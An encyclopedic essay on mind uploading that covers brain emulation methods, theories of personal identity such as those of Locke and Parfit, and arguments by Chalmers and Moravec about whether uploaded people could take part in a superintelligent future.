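# Mind uploading, personal identity, and whether uploaded people could share in the growth of a superintelligence

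## What uploading is and what it would have to preserve

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In the usual version, technicians record the structure of the person's brain in great detail and then run a computer model that works the way that brain did. The word "upload" can mean either the running model or the act of making it. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the most advanced models of whole nervous systems are of worms, flies and young fish. If the procedure worked, the model would remember the person's childhood and recognise her friends. It is harder to say whether she would then be alive in the computer, or dead with something very like her in her place.

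*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that most later writers start from, traces the idea of uploading to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic parts one at a time, without a break in consciousness. Science fiction writers picked it up in the 1950s. Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical study in 1989, and at about the same time the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children*. Part of the appeal is the hope of outliving one's body, and part is the hope of keeping up with machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

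### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom call the technical goal whole brain emulation. A simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation also has to go through the same internal steps.

They state the difference mathematically. At time t, a brain in state x(t) receives input I and produces output O(t). Its state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state by another rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own states X(t) and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f once the model's states are paired with the brain's. Without that condition, a suitably chosen G could produce the right behaviour even if nothing inside the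 model resembled a brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood episode she never wrote down, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation of her brain would either recall the episode or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain.

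No model could strictly meet the mathematical standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between brain and model grow until the two diverge. But the brain is noisy anyway, so they accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, an upload could order tea on a day when the original would have ordered coffee and still count as a success.

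### Scanning and copying a brain

Scan-and-copy uploading would extend what neuroscientists already do with small animals. In the sequence Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers first record as much of the living brain's activity as they can. After death, they fix the brain chemically, remove it, and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph each section. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron across them, and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Chalmers's version starts from a frozen brain but is otherwise much the same.

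To turn a map of the brain's neurons and connections into a running model, modellers have to supply an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs and a strength for each connection. The equations range from simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold to detailed accounts of ions passing through channels in the cell membrane. Where recordings of the living brain exist, modellers adjust the numbers until the model fires as the brain did. Where there are no recordings, they must infer the numbers from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined because electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines a connection's strength. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings to act in before anyone can compare its behaviour with the original's.

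No step in this sequence requires anyone to understand how the brain thinks, which Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the method's great attraction. They expect that a complete list of parts, with the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough to reproduce memory and character. The method assumes that brains have what they call scale separation, meaning that events below some level of detail make no difference to the larger ones. Computers have this property, since one can emulate a machine's logic without modelling the currents in its wires, but brains may not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if brains lack it. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts placed the necessary level somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, which would require scans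 with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of single synapses measures about a cubic millimetre.

Slicing destroys the brain, so this form of uploading is destructive. A nondestructive form would scan a living brain without harming it, so the person would get up from the scanner while an upload of her started running elsewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom thought its prospects were poor, because magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method they considered possible even in principle, and the movement of water in living tissue blurs its images far too much to show single synapses. Nondestructive uploading still comes up in almost every philosophical discussion of the subject, because it leaves two candidates for being the original person.

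### Replacing a brain, or rebuilding one from records

Uploading could also be gradual. In the version that Chalmers calls nanotransfer, a microscopic device enters the brain and attaches itself to a single neuron. It records how the neuron responds to its inputs and which other cells it connects to, until it can predict the neuron's behaviour well enough to stand in for it. The device then replaces the neuron, either doing the processing on the spot or leaving receivers and transmitters there that connect by radio to a computer outside the skull. It repeats this with each neuron until no biological ones are left. If every substitute does exactly what the original neuron did, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the patient could talk throughout the procedure without noticing anything.

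Gradual replacement is much harder to engineer than slicing. The device must record a living, changing brain while connecting itself to it, without a fault, at a scale of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement would come first, because anyone with such equipment could also use it to take a brain apart and scan the pieces. People who favour gradual replacement do so mainly for philosophical reasons.

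Reconstructive uploading is a proposal for people whose brains no longer exist. It would build an emulation from what a person left behind, such as medical scans, genetic material, video recordings, letters, and the recollections of friends. Sandberg and Bostrom reject a closely related idea, recording everything a person sees and does, because the recording would contain too little information. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible connections, while a lifetime of recording comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. If any pattern of wiring were possible, specifying which connections exist would alone take more than ten times that many bits. Chalmers is more hopeful. He points out that human brains are not arbitrary tables of numbers, and that a superintelligent machine that knew the constraints on their structure might infer a great deal from limited evidence.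 He may be right about the general plan of a brain, and even about much of a person's character. But if a childhood episode left no trace in any record, a builder could not recover it even by knowing everything about brains in general.

### Exact likeness and being the same thing

If one of these methods worked perfectly, each neuron, and any other part of the brain that matters, would have a computational counterpart that turned the same inputs into the same outputs. These counterparts would affect one another in the same pattern as the originals. Chalmers calls such a system a functional isomorph of the brain, and admits that the notion assumes a computer can compute whatever a neuron does. Even if that is true, we still have to ask whether the person has survived.

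The word "same" can refer to two different relations. Two coins from one mint may be exactly alike, which philosophers call being qualitatively identical, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity is the relation that a thing has only to itself. A woman of seventy is numerically identical with the girl in an old photograph of her, even if she hardly resembles that girl. People often confuse the two relations, as when a family complains that an illness has made someone "a different person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of a woman named Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes greatly in character. Anyone who asks whether she is still the sort of person she was assumes that Baffles still exists. In destructive uploading, it is in doubt whether the original person still exists.

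Chalmers illustrates the difference by imagining a twin who is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The twin's brain has the same organization as his, and he supposes that the twin also has the same kinds of conscious experience. Yet if someone kills Chalmers, he dies even if the twin lives on. Since two different people can have brains with the same organization, preserving that organization, which is all that even a flawless upload promises to do, does not by itself preserve the person.

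The argument is hard to fault, but it does not show that an upload is someone else. The twin has no causal connection to Chalmers's mental life, whereas an upload would remember his lectures because he gave them, by a causal route that runs from his brain through the scanner to the computer. Perhaps likeness together with the right kind of history is enough, but it is hard to say which kind is right. The same encyclopedia entry describes a machine that records a person's complete state in one box and assembles a perfect copy in another. The copy's memories also come causally from the original, yet most people would still say that the original is the one who wakes up in the first box, even though neither of the two could tell from the inside which one he was.

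Asking an upload whether it is the same person who was scanned wouldn't settle the question for its friends either. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains and bodies after death, noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still express that enthusiasm because it is faithful. If the upload said it had survived, that would therefore be good evidence about the quality of the scan but no evidence that the person had survived.

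Another response is that a mind is like a novel rather than a particular thing such as a coin. A novel is distinct from its printed copies and survives the burning of one as long as others exist. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are like novels in this respect. A serious drawback is that one person could then exist in as many instances as a book has copies. Goldwater adds that the leading theories of personal identity all take the mind to be a particular thing.

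### Three families of theory

Those theories are attempts to state what makes a person at one time numerically identical with someone at another. They fall roughly into the three families that PhilPeople's *Survey questions* listed as options for professional philosophers in 2020.

The psychological family goes back to John Locke, who added a chapter on identity to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent Being, that has reason and reflection" and can consider itself as the same thing at different times. He held that a person remains the same through consciousness that reaches back to past thoughts and actions. In his best-known case, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings the prince's thoughts with it. The result is the same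 human being as the cobbler but the same person as the prince. Modern successors put less weight on memory alone and more on continuity among beliefs, intentions and traits. This family is the most favourable to uploading, because if a person goes where her psychology goes, she might live on in a computer as the prince did in the cobbler's body. Locke's case differs from uploading, however, because the prince moves and leaves nothing of himself behind, while a scanner makes a copy.

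Defenders of a biological view hold that a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. Many of them say that if surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would stay behind without a brain, which they admit is awkward. An upload made by scanning is neither the organism nor the brain, so on this view it cannot be the person, however exact a copy it is.

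Further-fact theorists reject both psychological and biological theories of personal identity. PhilPapers' *Theories of personal identity* calls those theories reductionist because they hold that identity over time consists in ordinary facts about bodies, brains and mental events. Nonreductionists think identity involves something more, such as a soul. On this view, an upload could inherit every memory and still lack whatever made the original the person she was, and no scan would show whether the upload had it.

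### Five questions

Anyone who hopes to share in the growth of machine intelligence by uploading needs more than a favourable theory of identity. Sandberg and Bostrom list separate success criteria for an emulation that behaves like one particular brain, one that has conscious experiences, and one that continues the original person, and they say it is not obvious how these are related. Five questions need answers, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

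A faithful emulation should have the person's own memories, skills and character, not merely those of a plausible human being. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a model may qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one, because faithfulness is a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the living original. According to a commentary on Chalmers published by IEET, any working model leaves out some biological detail, and nobody yet knows which details a "perfect" copy of a mind could do without.

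Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into two, asking first whether the upload would be conscious and then whether it would be the same person. An upload that behaved exactly like the person but felt nothing would be of little use to anyone who hoped to wake up as one. Philosophers who tie consciousness to biology expect uploads to feel nothing, while those who tie it to causal organization do not.

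The three families of theory disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Some philosophers think that strict identity is not what people should care about, and they ask instead whether the upload would have whatever relation to the original does matter.

A person might survive the transfer intact and then gradually disappear as the upload is improved. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expect that uploads would soon develop or be modified into superintelligences, systems far beyond the best human minds in nearly every intellectual activity. They offer little argument for the speed of this change, but some kind of growth is the purpose of uploading for people who want to keep up with machines. Growth could mean running faster, remembering more, existing in many copies, or acquiring a different mental design. Chalmers thinks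 it reasonable to believe that a person would survive even a complete redesign, provided that it happened one component at a time and each stage kept reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

Participation here means that the uploaded person's own thinking, choices and values help shape the growing superintelligence. An upload could live on for centuries, conscious and recognisably herself, without participating, much as a pensioner may live comfortably on dividends from a company she neither understands nor influences.

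## The case for joining a superintelligent future by uploading

People who want to upload to keep up with machines expect the machines to pull ahead of humans first. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers (2010) takes as his starting point in *The Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

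Chalmers adds an argument about speed, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that programs design the computers they run on, and that each doubling of computer speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Physics rules that out, and Yudkowsky has since stopped endorsing his version. Chalmers's own case for superintelligence doesn't depend on this argument. But he thinks human brains are probably not anywhere near the physical limits of speed or intelligence, which leaves machines a lot of room to surpass them.

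### From Good to Kurzweil

Good's passage is about machines leaving people behind, and Hans Moravec asked whether people could go with them. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that described their discoveries in "baby-talk". He wanted people to be "full, unfettered players in this new superintelligent game".

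The novelist Vernor Vinge named the prospect "the singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, partly from estimates of when engineers could emulate a whole brain. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil forecasts how and when people might merge with AI, according to the newsletter Absolutely Agentic.

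Philosophers came to the subject late. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recalls that as a student he believed he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, although he had already come across it in *Mind Children*. Of the 26 articles commenting on his 2010 paper, he counts about four, including Kurzweil's, that wholeheartedly endorsed the prospect and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected it.

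### Four places for human beings

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines. They might die out. They might live in isolation, with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group inhabits a virtual world. They might live alongside the machines as inferiors. Or they might become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration.

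He dismisses extinction as obviously bad in terms of self-interest. He thinks isolation would put many people off because it would mean ignoring progress elsewhere. He objects to inferiority because the machines would almost certainly run so much faster than people that a shared life might be unworkable, and because living beside them could make human lives much less significant. He accepts that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer.

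The case against isolation is weak. Amish farmers already choose a mild form of it, and they haven't obviously chosen badly. Chalmers could strengthen the case with his point elsewhere in the paper that humans cannot expect to survive in the long run beside powerful machines that are indifferent to them. Isolation would then be safe only if the machines cared enough to leave people alone. The options also don't exclude one another, since some people might integrate while their neighbours stayed as they were.

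Some critics think that integration is a form of extinction. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the future OpenAI's head hopes for would involve the complete disappearance of humanity. Whether that is a fair description of uploading depends on whether uploads are the same people whose brains they came from. If they are, the biological species could end while each of its members lived on, but otherwise a world of uploads would be one in which everyone had died.

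### Why the brain would have to go

A short argument leads from Chalmers's preference for integration to uploading:

1. It is much better to be a peer of superintelligent systems than to be their inferior.
2. A peer has to match their speed and capacity.
3. In the long run, no mind with a biological core can match them.
4. So anyone who wants the better life will eventually have to replace that core.

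Chalmers qualifies the conclusion with "probably". The conclusion is also not enough to give a person a reason to upload, because she gains nothing by replacing her brain unless she survives the replacement.

The second step is plausible if the difference in speed is large. Moravec imagines an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than she did before. If a friend with an ordinary brain took a minute to answer her, the wait would feel to her like nearly seventeen hours. They might stay friends but would find it hard to work together.

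Moravec defends the third step by looking at ways to improve people while keeping their biological brains. Genetic engineers might design children with better brains, but those brains would still be made of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times per second. Computer components already switched billions of times per second in 1989. Protein also tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, so he calls a genetically engineered superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might instead put a living brain into a robot body. That would remove most physical limitations but leave what Moravec considers the biggest handicap, the brain's fixed intelligence.

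A brain can be as capable as a computer despite its slow neurons, because so many of them work at once. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which sends the brain about a million results ten times per second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gives ten trillion instructions per second for the brain, or 10,000 times the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. He still expected computers to overtake the brain, because the cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years and the brain was not improving. The third step therefore depends on machines continuing to improve, not just on neurons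 being slow.

His solution is to upload the brain gradually, layer by layer instead of neuron by neuron. After the robot surgeon models each layer, the patient can press a button to let the program briefly take over from it. Once she is satisfied that she feels no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, she gets a new body.

She can then start to grow by thinking a thousand times faster. That would fit almost a century of experience into a month, so she would need far more memory and a much higher resistance to boredom. She can also copy herself and merge the copies' memories, or take in other people's. Moravec expects that she will be overwhelmingly tempted to exchange her own skills for better ones, and that she will eventually remember mostly things that happened to others. He starts by asking whether "you and I, personally" could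 share in the future, but in the civilization he ends up describing, identity has lost its present meaning and there may be no particular person left to share in that future.

### Why an implant might not be enough

A less drastic way to keep up would be to leave the brain in the skull and connect it to a computer. People in Silicon Valley call the eventual fusion of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge". Vance describes an early step towards it in *The Merge*. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. A robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

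Implants of this kind usually serve one area of the brain, and deeper electrodes risk damaging the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes how the company Merge Labs hopes to reach far more neurons with ultrasound and with proteins that make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain with a resolution of about a hundred microns. That is at least 2,000 times coarser than whole brain emulation would probably require, so the device could not also scan brains for uploading.

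Chalmers's argument would apply even to a perfect implant. He accepts brain enhancement as one route to integration, so an implant might be enough for a time. But a faster connection moves signals in and out of the brain more quickly without speeding up the neurons. As the computer improved, the brain would either hold it back or do a shrinking share of the thinking.

Someone who preferred an implant could reply that the computer would by then be part of her mind, so she as a whole could match the machines. That seems a fair answer to the third step, and the implant would spare her the risks of uploading. Her neurons would contribute very little to her intelligence, but on a biological view of identity she would have an excellent reason to keep them.

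### What technology leaders say about merging

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI had better be on one team. Otherwise, he foresaw humanity being a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman mainly wants to avoid a fight, whereas Chalmers wants integration because he thinks a peer's life is better. Altman also uses "merge" very loosely. He wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

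In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", though TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* also quotes him as saying that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and predicts that brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that such an interface was "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence) because it would make AGI meaningful to people. He expected the work to take many years.

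Some people might not have a free choice. According to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), entrepreneurs and investors anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

Musk's recent remarks are harder to reconcile. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) attributes to him the claim that the company's implants could one day provide "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The goals reported in Priyadarshini's *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (2026) are medical, such as helping people who are paralysed or blind. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he suggests that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence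 beyond Earth, which wouldn't require anyone to join the machines.

OpenAI and the founders of Merge Labs are offering people a better connection to the brains they already have. Their plans show that people want to keep up with AI and will invest serious money in it, but they give little support to the claim that people must give up their brains to do so.

### Starting with human values

Uploading could also benefit people who never upload. Chalmers expects systems made by emulating or enhancing humans to share the basic values of the people they came from. The builders of any other kind of AI have to give it values, and they could fail without making it malicious. A powerful system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence could destroy humanity. Human values have faults, but at least people understand those faults well. Chalmers's first maxim for approaching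 an intelligence explosion is therefore to build human-based AI first, if possible.

An upload's inherited human values could change for the worse. An upload who valued her own survival might come to care more about uploads than about biological people, and whoever ran her might alter her values. Even values that everyone approved of at the start might not last until superintelligence. Chalmers connects this with an old dispute between Hume and Kant, in which he leans towards Hume. If Hume was right that a perfectly rational mind can have any values, starting with human ones matters a great deal. If Kant was right that reason itself supports some values over others, a sufficiently intelligent upload might reject the values she began with, and a machine with no human ancestry might arrive at good ones by itself.

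He also says that this motive serves human self-interest more clearly than it serves morality. The moral argument could favor either enhancing human beings or creating an objectively better species. The motive also gives any particular person little reason to upload. If human-derived minds made the world safer, she would benefit whether or not her own mind was among them, and it would matter more that the first uploads were decent people.

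### Life as an inferior

The weakest step in the argument for integration is the claim that being a peer is much better than being an inferior. Machines that cared about people could remove much of the practical difficulty of being an inferior. For example, a fast system could answer at human speed and do something else while it waited. Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, expects people who cannot compete with AI to lose their main source of income, along with whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status they got from work. He also expects AI to create enormous wealth, so a benevolent superintelligence could easily replace the income.

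It would have more trouble replacing the rest, but people already find meaning in activities at which they are far outclassed. Amateur chess players keep playing although a phone can beat them. Most people have never contributed anything to physics and don't think their lives are worse for it. The loss would fall hardest on people who care about being the first to discover something, and Chalmers notes that some intellectual work might come to seem pointless. The researcher Moravec dreaded having the universe explained to him in baby-talk, though others might be delighted to have it explained at all.

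How much people would have to regret about remaining inferior to a superintelligence depends on what it valued. If it valued only their happiness, it might keep them contented but give them no say in anything, which would leave plenty to regret. There would be much less if it also valued their freedom and friendships. They would still depend on its goodwill, and this dependence is a better argument for integration than the loss of significance, because a peer of the superintelligence could do more to protect herself if that goodwill ended. But she would have to keep growing to remain a peer, and Chalmers himself lists constant competition among the ways an intelligence explosion could make life worse.

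Chalmers mentions that a superintelligence that cared about people might also offer to enhance them later. People could then live comfortably as its inferiors while they decided whether to accept, and many might choose to stay as they were. Those who shared Moravec's wish to be players would still have a reason to upload, if they would be the ones who woke up in the computer.

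## The view that psychological continuity is enough for survival

People who expect to wake up in the computer usually rely on a later version of Locke's theory. Locke thought that a person extends back only as far as her memory does, which would make it impossible to forget anything one had done. In "What We Believe Ourselves to Be", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit objects that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning, although he certainly did. His revised version of the theory has become very influential. Chalmers describes much of his discussion of uploading as an extension of what Parfit wrote about other imaginary machines.

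### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections. A connection holds whenever someone remembers an experience she had earlier, acts on an intention she formed earlier, or still has a belief, desire or other psychological feature she had earlier. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one.

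A single psychological connection between a person at one time and a person at another would not be enough to make them the same person. Parfit doubts that anyone could define exactly how many are enough, but he says the connections over a day are enough if there are at least half as many as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He calls having enough of these connections strong connectedness.

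Identity is transitive. If Bertie is Russell, and Russell is the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie is that author. Strong connectedness is not transitive, so identity cannot consist in it. A woman of seventy may be strongly connected to herself yesterday, and so on day by day back to her childhood, yet have very few direct connections with the girl she once was. Parfit therefore defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive, and it links the woman to the girl through the days between them.

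According to Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if

1. the two are psychologically continuous,
2. their continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. it has not taken a branching form, as it would if the past person had two successors.

He adds that a person's identity over time just consists in facts like these. The brain matters only if the right kind of cause has to involve it.

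### The right kind of cause

The criterion needs a causal condition because people can seem to remember something they experienced without really remembering it. Parfit imagines a climbing accident that knocks him unconscious. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember their last few experiences before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from the conversation rather than the experience.

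Parfit distinguishes three readings of "the right kind of cause":

- On the narrow reading, continuity must have its normal cause. Memories normally depend on the continued existence of the brain, so a scan-and-copy upload is not the original person, however accurate it is.
- On the wide reading, any reliable cause will do. An upload can be the original person if the procedure dependably produces minds that are continuous with the people scanned.
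- On the widest reading, any cause will do. Even a machine that nearly always failed would preserve the person on the one occasion when it worked.

The difference between the wide and widest readings could matter to early uploaders. Suppose the first machine ruins 49 scans out of 50, and the fiftieth produces an upload with all the patient's memories and character. The machine is unreliable, so she has probably died on the wide reading but survived on the widest. Yet a perfected machine would have produced an identical upload, and it is hard to see why the other 49 patients' failed scans should matter to her.

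Parfit thinks that we need not choose between the readings. He compares continuity that has an abnormal cause to artificial eyes that send the brain the same signals as natural ones. Even if a patient with such eyes doesn't really see, because seeing must have its normal cause, what the patient has would be just as good. Parfit claims that continuity without its normal cause would likewise be as good as identity, even though it might not amount to identity. But sight is valuable for the knowledge and pleasure it gives, and artificial eyes would give these to the same patient. A defender of the biological view will reply that an upload gives the benefits of survival to somebody else.

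Reconstructive uploading is a harder case even on the widest reading. If builders worked from a dead woman's letters, some of the upload's memories would at least depend on her experiences, because she wrote the letters after having them. Where the builders relied on what her friends had seen, the upload would be like the climber in Parfit's example, who seems to remember hearing a shout only because his companion later told him about it.

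The narrow reading may have a fair number of supporters. Chalmers reports a 2009 PhilPapers survey in which 34 per cent of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, against 17 per cent for a biological view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, though it did not ask about uploading. Of those who favoured a psychological view, 67 per cent thought the traveller would survive and 22 per cent thought she would die. The 22 per cent could be consistent, since the traveller does die on the narrow reading.

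### Three faulty uploads

No real scan would be perfect, so it matters how much an upload could lose. Suppose that nearly everyone has at least 4,000 direct connections from one day to the next. By Parfit's rule, 2,000 are then enough. Technicians scan a woman in the evening, destroying her brain, and start a single upload of her the next morning. The results below use the wide reading of the criterion and assume that the machine reliably performs at the stated level.

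| Connections kept | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 3,800 | Strongly connected, so the upload is the same person |
| 60 per cent | 2,400 | Strongly connected, so the upload is the same person |
| 40 per cent | 1,600 | Below the level that Parfit's rule counts as enough, so the rule does not establish that the upload is the same person |

Identity has no degrees, so the 60 per cent upload is the original woman just as fully as the 95 per cent upload is. Yet the 60 per cent upload may have lost her profession, her second language and most of her memories of her children. Parfit's rule counts connections without weighing them by importance, so 1,600 trivial losses would count the same as the 1,600 she would most regret.

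Parfit's claim leaves open whether the 40 per cent upload is the same person. He says that half the normal number of connections is enough, but not that anything less is too little, and he thinks a precise boundary would be implausible. He also accepts that some questions about identity have no answer. Parfit (1973) writes that identity is "all-or-nothing" only in its logic, while "in its nature it has degrees". The woman waiting for her scan will find this hard to believe, because it seems to her that either she will wake up or she won't. Parfit suggests that people feel this way partly because they project their emotions onto the case. If he is right, she knows everything there is to know about her prospects once she knows which 1,600 connections will hold.

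Survival also depends on whether the loss happens in one transfer or several. Suppose the woman goes through a 60 per cent transfer, lives long enough to fill the gaps with new memories and beliefs, and then goes through another. Each transfer satisfies the rule, so she is still the same person, although she may have only 36 per cent of what she started with, less than the upload that kept 40 per cent. Continuity can hold even when she has lost nearly everything she values about herself, which is a good reason to agree with Parfit that connectedness matters more than continuity.

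### Arguments from replicas

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) defends the psychological view with thought experiments about replicas made of flesh. He assumes that computers can be conscious and that a scan can capture everything relevant in a brain. He argues that if a person could survive a move from one human body to another, she could also survive a move to a computer.

Walker imagines that aliens who can see the future warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies may live. Most of the people he asked wanted the replica to live. Walker stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live with the damage than die. He argues that, under these conditions, choosing the replica makes sense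 only if you expect to survive as the replica.

An informal poll is weak evidence, and people may fail to follow the stipulations. Someone who picks the replica may still be thinking of her family, or of the book she wants finished. Walker admits that the story won't convince every opponent.

Walker also imagines that aliens have been rebuilding everyone's bodies out of new matter every night, because radiation from an ancient war would otherwise kill us within three days. If survival requires the same body to continue, you would have come into existence last night. Walker thinks hardly anyone who learned about the aliens would believe this. People would not disown their children or hand back their driving licences as somebody else's.

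He is probably right about how people would behave, but their behaviour doesn't establish whether they are the same people as the day before. Even if the people who woke each morning were new, the children would need looking after, and those who remembered and loved them would be the obvious ones to do it. The story shows that psychological continuity could support nearly everything we rely on identity for in practice, which is closer to Parfit's eventual conclusion than to Walker's.

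Walker's legal argument has the same limitation. If the law treated replicas as new people, a murderer could destroy his body in a replicating machine, and the replica that walked out would be legally innocent. Legislators would have a good reason to hold the replica responsible, but they could do so without deciding whether it was the same person as the murderer.

### Two successors

The psychological view faces its hardest problem when one person has two successors. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, adapts this problem to uploading. If technicians run an upload (B) of a woman (A) on Computer 1 and nowhere else, then B is A, at least on the wide reading. The problem arises when they also run a second upload of her (C) on Computer 2.

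A cannot be identical to both B and C, because B and C would then be identical to each other. They are two things, since they run on different machines and will soon have different thoughts, and someone could delete one and leave the other running. A cannot be only one of them either, because neither has a better claim to be her. So she is neither, as Parfit's condition against branching implies.

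Oddly, whether the woman survives on Computer 1 now depends on whether someone in another room switches on Computer 2, although that changes nothing on Computer 1. Weir quotes Parfit's question, "how can a double success be a failure?" If having one upload is as good as ordinary survival, adding another can't make it as bad as death.

Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. In his view, the woman has reason to care about what he calls relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. She would bear this relation to a single upload, and she bears it to both uploads even though she is identical to neither. Chalmers suggests calling the relation survival, so that one person could survive as two.

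In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit describes a man who travels by teletransporter. One day a new scanner sends his blueprint to Mars without destroying his body, but it damages his heart, and he learns he will die within days. He talks to his replica by video link. The replica loves the man's wife, and will care for his children and finish his book. Parfit claims that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people think this man's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death.

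In Parfit's example, a man is scanned on Earth and a replica of him is made on Mars, but he walks out of the scanner alive. The claim that having a replica is about as good as surviving is easier to believe of him before the scan than after it. Before the scan, the replica will continue everything in his mind. Afterwards, he starts to have thoughts that the replica won't share. If he lives only a few days, little is lost by Parfit's standards, but if he lived for ten years, the replica would have nothing from those years. A scan kept as a backup would therefore preserve less of a person with every year that passes.

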